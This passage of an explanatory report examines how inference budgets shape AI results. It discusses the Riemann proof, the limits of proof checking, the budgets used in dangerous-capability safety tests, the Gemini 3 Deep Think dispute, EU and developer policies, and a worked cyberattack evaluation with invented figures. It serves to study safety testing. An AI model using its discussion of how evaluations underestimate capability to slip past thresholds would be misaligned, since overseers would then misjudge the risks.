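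A developer that searches thousands of problems can also present only the ones that suit its model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argues that this objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis because people had named it as a test of advanced AI for decades beforehand. He is largely right about the choice of problem. A proof of any of several other famous conjectures would have attracted similar attention, but there are far fewer than 4,000 of those. Forecasters also hadn't expected a proof so soon. Tao had suggested a month earlier that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

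Naming a problem in advance doesn't show how many teams tried it, what they spent or how much their mathematicians contributed. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. The Riemann proof is strong evidence of what an expert can achieve with Claude and an unknown budget. FrontierMath Erdős is better evidence of what a model can do alone, at a known price, on problems of this general kind. Astra's 3% there is compatible with the Riemann proof because the two results measure different things.

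### Work that no proof checker can judge

All these successes benefited from unusually good checking. An agent can submit a Lean proof, read the error message and try again, even thousands of times. A developer can run 4,000 searches and discard most of the output, because software can identify the correct proofs. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to anything "you can definitely test", but a lot of valuable work can't be tested that way.

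Even within mathematics, weaker checks may not settle whether an answer is correct. Another Epoch AI benchmark of open problems asks for objects that a purpose-built program can test, such as a graph with certain properties. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because the programs for testing answers to them might have missed correct solutions. HorizonMath, another group's benchmark, accepts some formulas because they match a number to high precision, but these remain conjectures until someone proves them.

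Checking written proofs by hand is more flexible but takes a lot of expert time. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which describes the company's attempts at a set of research problems, says correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In the second round of First Proof, 30 referees assessed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees per submission. The organisers would have to repeat this for every new system.

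In Epoch AI's test, Astra's failed runs ended without a proof that Lean accepted, so nobody had to read them. Without Lean, each might have ended with a long, plausible and wrong argument. If two experts each had to spend ten hours on each of the 68 submissions, at $150 an hour, checking would cost $204,000. That is $102,000 for each of the two solutions, about ten times as much as the compute. If the experts wrongly accepted three of the other 66 arguments, false successes would outnumber real ones.

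Mathematicians also want more than a correct proof. Alpöge had a machine-written version of his argument that ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he considered it unreadable. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, objected that the proof doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Lean doesn't check whether an argument is illuminating or a question is fruitful.

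Outside mathematics, checking an answer may take years or never happen. A model can propose an economic policy or a drug for a slow disease in minutes, but a thousand more proposals don't help much if nobody can pick out the best one. Models might still apply methods they learned from checkable problems, such as looking for counterexamples and abandoning a bad approach. Testers could measure this with questions whose answers will become known later, such as the outcome of a clinical trial that is still running. Each model would submit one answer per question with a small budget and one with a large budget. If the answers are no more accurate with the large budget, success on proofs with large budgets is a poor guide to this kind of work.

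## Choosing the test budget for a safety decision

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with a published policy for such risks, the first dating from September 2023. These policies set thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs extra safeguards. A model may be below a threshold at one inference budget and above it at another, so the choice of budget can determine whether the developer adds the safeguards.

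In his lecture slides, Brown calls safety evaluations "broken" for this reason. He estimates that typical test budgets are below $100 and that a dedicated state could easily spend $10 million on inference. If he is right, such a state could spend at least 100,000 times as much as a typical tester. His figure for test budgets roughly fits AISI's hacking exercises, where no run cost more than $60.

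### The Gemini 3 Deep Think dispute

The problem came up publicly in February 2026, when Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that follows several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, lists record scores in mathematics, programming and science, but no tests for dangerous abilities. Google had done more for earlier versions. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that Google published a safety review with the Gemini 2.5 version in 2025. According to eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra Users*, Google released the first Gemini 3 version only after a period of safety testing.

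Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, asked where the safety report was. He argued that scrutinizing companies that disclose risks, but not those that publish nothing, creates bad incentives. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, reports that Google corrected its first statement and then said its safety policy didn't require a new evaluation. Google added that it had done extra testing anyway and would share the results.

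Brown, who works for a competitor, thought the critics were focusing on the wrong issue. He argued that anyone willing to build a harness and pay for more inference could already get abilities far beyond Deep Think's from released models. In his view, developers should therefore have tested those models at high budgets in the first place, for example by estimating what $1,000 of inference could achieve with a very good harness. If Google had done this for Gemini 3 Pro, he reasoned, releasing Deep Think would have changed little except to give casual users a good harness.

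Mowshowitz agreed that Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro this way if outsiders could build an equally good harness. If they couldn't, he wrote, Deep Think needed its own tests. He also noted that much of the difficulty of using more inference is working out how to do it. A product that lets anyone buy $1,000 of inference for a question therefore gives a malicious user a real advantage.

The Deep Think upgrade ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google launched slightly later, in the week of 20 February, as Swagath (2026) reported in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*. Both men wrote as if the upgrade ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Outsiders could not have built the same system, because they didn't yet have the model. The new model also seems to account for most of the improvement. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.1% and Deep Think 84.6%, so 46 of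 the 53.5 points came with the change of model, as did 6.9 of the 10.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. This weakens Brown's argument about Deep Think, but his general case for testing at high budgets doesn't depend on that argument.

Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), says the company evaluated the model fully, focusing on Deep Think mode, and that the model reached none of Google's "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. In cybersecurity, the model had passed an earlier warning level, as its predecessor had, so Google tested it with and without Deep Think. For the same inference cost, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think. Even at high levels of inference, Deep Think didn't appear to make the model more capable.

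If the tests were sound, Deep Think added little to the danger of cyberattacks, and a more expensive mode isn't always more dangerous. But the card doesn't give the budgets in tokens or dollars, so outsiders can't tell whether "high levels of inference" meant $100 per task or $100,000. Deep Think users also got the upgrade before the results were published.

### What developers have to do

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, contains the most explicit requirements. Developers who sign it recognise that a risk assessment should cover "the computing resources available at inference", as far as they are foreseeable, and agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the elicitation must match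 both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects customers to use it. The listed methods include adapting inference compute.

The Code is optional, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers to enforce the rules began on 2 August 2026. Under the Code, developers also choose the size of the budget. The Future of Life Institute found that the practices in developers' reports included flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 scores in tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Five attempts may be far fewer than an attacker would make. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 10% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but a 99.996% chance in 500.

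Google updated its policy two months after the dispute. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind says it seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its tests, but doesn't say how much is appropriate. It acknowledges that others may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities, and concludes that it needs to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect others to try significantly harder than it does.

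Some of the thresholds in Google's policy indicate whose budget matters. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help for "low to medium resourced actors", so a success that only a rich state could afford wouldn't cross it. One of the thresholds for AI research requires the model to do a research team's work at roughly comparable cost. The cybersecurity threshold doesn't specify the attacker's resources or the cost.

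After a further round of training, Google first checks whether the new version of a model has materially different abilities. A mode like Deep Think can raise performance without further training by using more inference, so on a narrow reading of this policy, it might never trigger a new assessment.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for tests that approximate what an adversary could get out of the model, including at its most capable settings. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly aimed to give testers enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which is built around published risk reports. Both testing aims favor large budgets, but outsiders can check whether a developer met them only if the developer publishes the budgets it used.

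### Why training compute is a poor guide

Governments have mostly decided which models to regulate by looking at training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and a 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord argues that inference scaling threatens this whole approach, because extra inference could make a model below the line as capable as one above it. He offers a rule of thumb, with each increase counted in powers of ten:

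effective increase = increase in training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸, above both thresholds. The MIRI fellow's later estimate of the same trade-off implies a value close to 0.7.

The rule stops working where performance levels off. Ord doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute, although he expects developers to keep raising the plateaus. He also considers two changes to the thresholds. Regulators could count inference compute as well, but they would then be regulating what people do with a model instead of the model itself. Or they could set a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, which would make the rules more complicated and the thresholds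 less clear.

The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter also had doubts about the threshold. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they say they assumed that only about 5–15 companies would have to meet its systemic-risk obligations. They also say that a threshold that suited a handful of models when the Act passed may soon no longer be suitable.

Some of the effects Ord describes would reduce risk. If each task takes 100 times more inference compute, a developer can run only a hundredth as many copies of a new model on the same chips, so its arrival changes the world less abruptly. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than hiring those people, which would give researchers and governments time to study the systems. Stolen or openly published models would also be less useful to anyone who couldn't pay to run them. But rich users would get better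 answers than poor ones. Governments would also find it harder to track AI development by watching the largest data centres, because inference can be spread across many sites.

These effects depend on developers using the extra inference mainly to serve customers. Developers could also use it to produce better training data, or to repeatedly train a model to imitate its own slower, more careful work. Ord thinks the second method might lead to explosive growth in ability. The resulting model would be cheap to run, so neither its price nor the budget per task would slow its spread.

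### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether two new models, A and B, could help a criminal group break into company networks. The developer's policy requires extra safeguards if the group could break into a quarter of its targets with a model's help. All the figures in this example are invented.

The developer first has to specify who the attacker is and what resources it has. In this example, the developer assumes a group of hackers that would spend up to $2,000 on compute per network. It also has to decide what harness the group could build or download, and how the group would know that an attack had worked. Hackers can see whether they got into the network, so oracle feedback is realistic in this test. It would be less realistic in a test about biological weapons, because someone without a laboratory couldn't check the model's instructions.

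The developer then runs each model three times against each of 40 simulated networks, with a cap of $2,000 per run, and uses the same runs to get results for smaller budgets. The table shows each model's reach, defined here as the number of networks it broke into in at least two of the three runs.

| Budget per run | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | 3 |
| $100 | 4 | 4 |
| $1,000 | 7 | 4 |
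| $2,000 | 8 | 4 |

With a cap of $100, both models would have scored 10% and passed, but larger budgets show that they are very different. Model B's reach stops rising at around $100, so that is roughly its minimum informative budget, the smallest budget at which a failure reflects the model and not just the cap. Model A's reach is still rising at $2,000, so its minimum informative budget is higher than that, if it has one. AISI, which is developing this idea, reports reach and reliability at each budget to distinguish a weak model from one whose budget was too small.

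Model A's 20% is below the threshold of 25%, but 40 networks are too few to be sure that its true success rate is. If they are a random sample of possible targets, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 35%. For model B, it runs from 4% to 23%. Google uses "alert thresholds" to deal with this kind of uncertainty. They are meant to prompt a closer look before a model reaches a critical level, but they give little protection unless the test budget is realistic. If this developer had set an alert at 15%, model A would have triggered it at $1,000 or more but not at $100.

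Model A gains three networks with each tenfold increase in budget. If that trend continues in a straight line, it would reach ten networks, a quarter of the total, at $10,000 per run. The group can't afford that yet, but it could once the price falls fivefold. That would take 8 to 12 months at Epoch AI's estimate of a five- to tenfold fall each year, or less than five months at the 73-fold a year in the MIRI fellow's analysis. A cautious developer would retest within four months, and sooner if someone publishes a better harness. Newer models account for part of the fall in price, so the group might get the ability from another company's model first.

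For a state with $10 million to spend on each network, extending the same line gives 19 successes out of 40. This is close to a guess, because the tested budgets span just over two powers of ten and the projection goes nearly four further. Running all the tests at that budget would cost up to $1.2 billion. The developer could instead make a few very long runs on networks that model A failed to enter. One success would show that such a state has something to gain, but a few failures would prove little. The developer should also ask how much the model adds to what the state's own hackers can already do.

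In this example, model A needs safeguards now and model B can wait for its next scheduled test. If the developer runs model A on its own servers, it can watch for customers who spend thousands of dollars attacking one network, and cut them off. It loses that option if the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are published or stolen. For models at its cybersecurity threshold, Google DeepMind recommends protecting the weights against well-resourced non-state attackers. It thinks stronger security probably isn't worth the harm to innovation, because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft.

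### Cost, false alarms and widespread misuse

Testing each model in the example at a realistic budget of $2,000 per run would cost up to $240,000, compared with $12,000 at $100 per run. Time may be a harder limit than money. Palazzolo reports in *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder* that models can now work on a task for days, so testing them can take days too. She quotes Brown as saying that they will soon be able to "work for weeks or indefinitely". Brown admits that the only sure way to learn what a model will do after a month is to run it for a month. Developers can't wait that long for every release, and delaying a release also keeps a useful model from people who defend networks.

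They can shorten the wait by starting long runs on an earlier version of the model, or by releasing the finished version to a small group while the runs continue. Google DeepMind already allows low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers, without a full assessment. However, a result from an earlier version may be out of date by release, because newer models tend to gain more from large budgets.

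A test at a very high budget can also raise a false alarm. If a model can design a dangerous weapon only with $1 million of compute, few people can afford to use it for that, and those who can might be able to hire experts instead. Safeguards would then burden ordinary users for little benefit. Brown sees such results mainly as early warnings, because an ability that costs $1 million today "might cost $100 next year". That would be a 10,000-fold drop, which would take about four to six years at Epoch AI's estimated rate. A high-budget success is therefore a good reason to prepare safeguards and schedule another test, but a weaker reason to hold back a model that low-budget attackers can't yet misuse.

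Low-budget results are more informative about widespread misuse because many more people can afford to try it. Suppose 10,000 amateurs each spend $20 on an attack with a 1-in-500 chance of success, while five well-funded groups each spend $1 million on an attack with a 60% chance. On average, the amateurs succeed 20 times and the well-funded groups three times. If a convenient product raises the amateurs' chance to 1 in 100, they succeed 100 times, even though the best score at $1 million hasn't changed. For frauds and small break-ins, where the number of attacks matters most, a developer would learn more from many cheap runs with the product as sold. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people in a single use, the well-funded groups' three attacks could do far more harm than the amateurs' 100, and only the expensive runs would give any warning of them.
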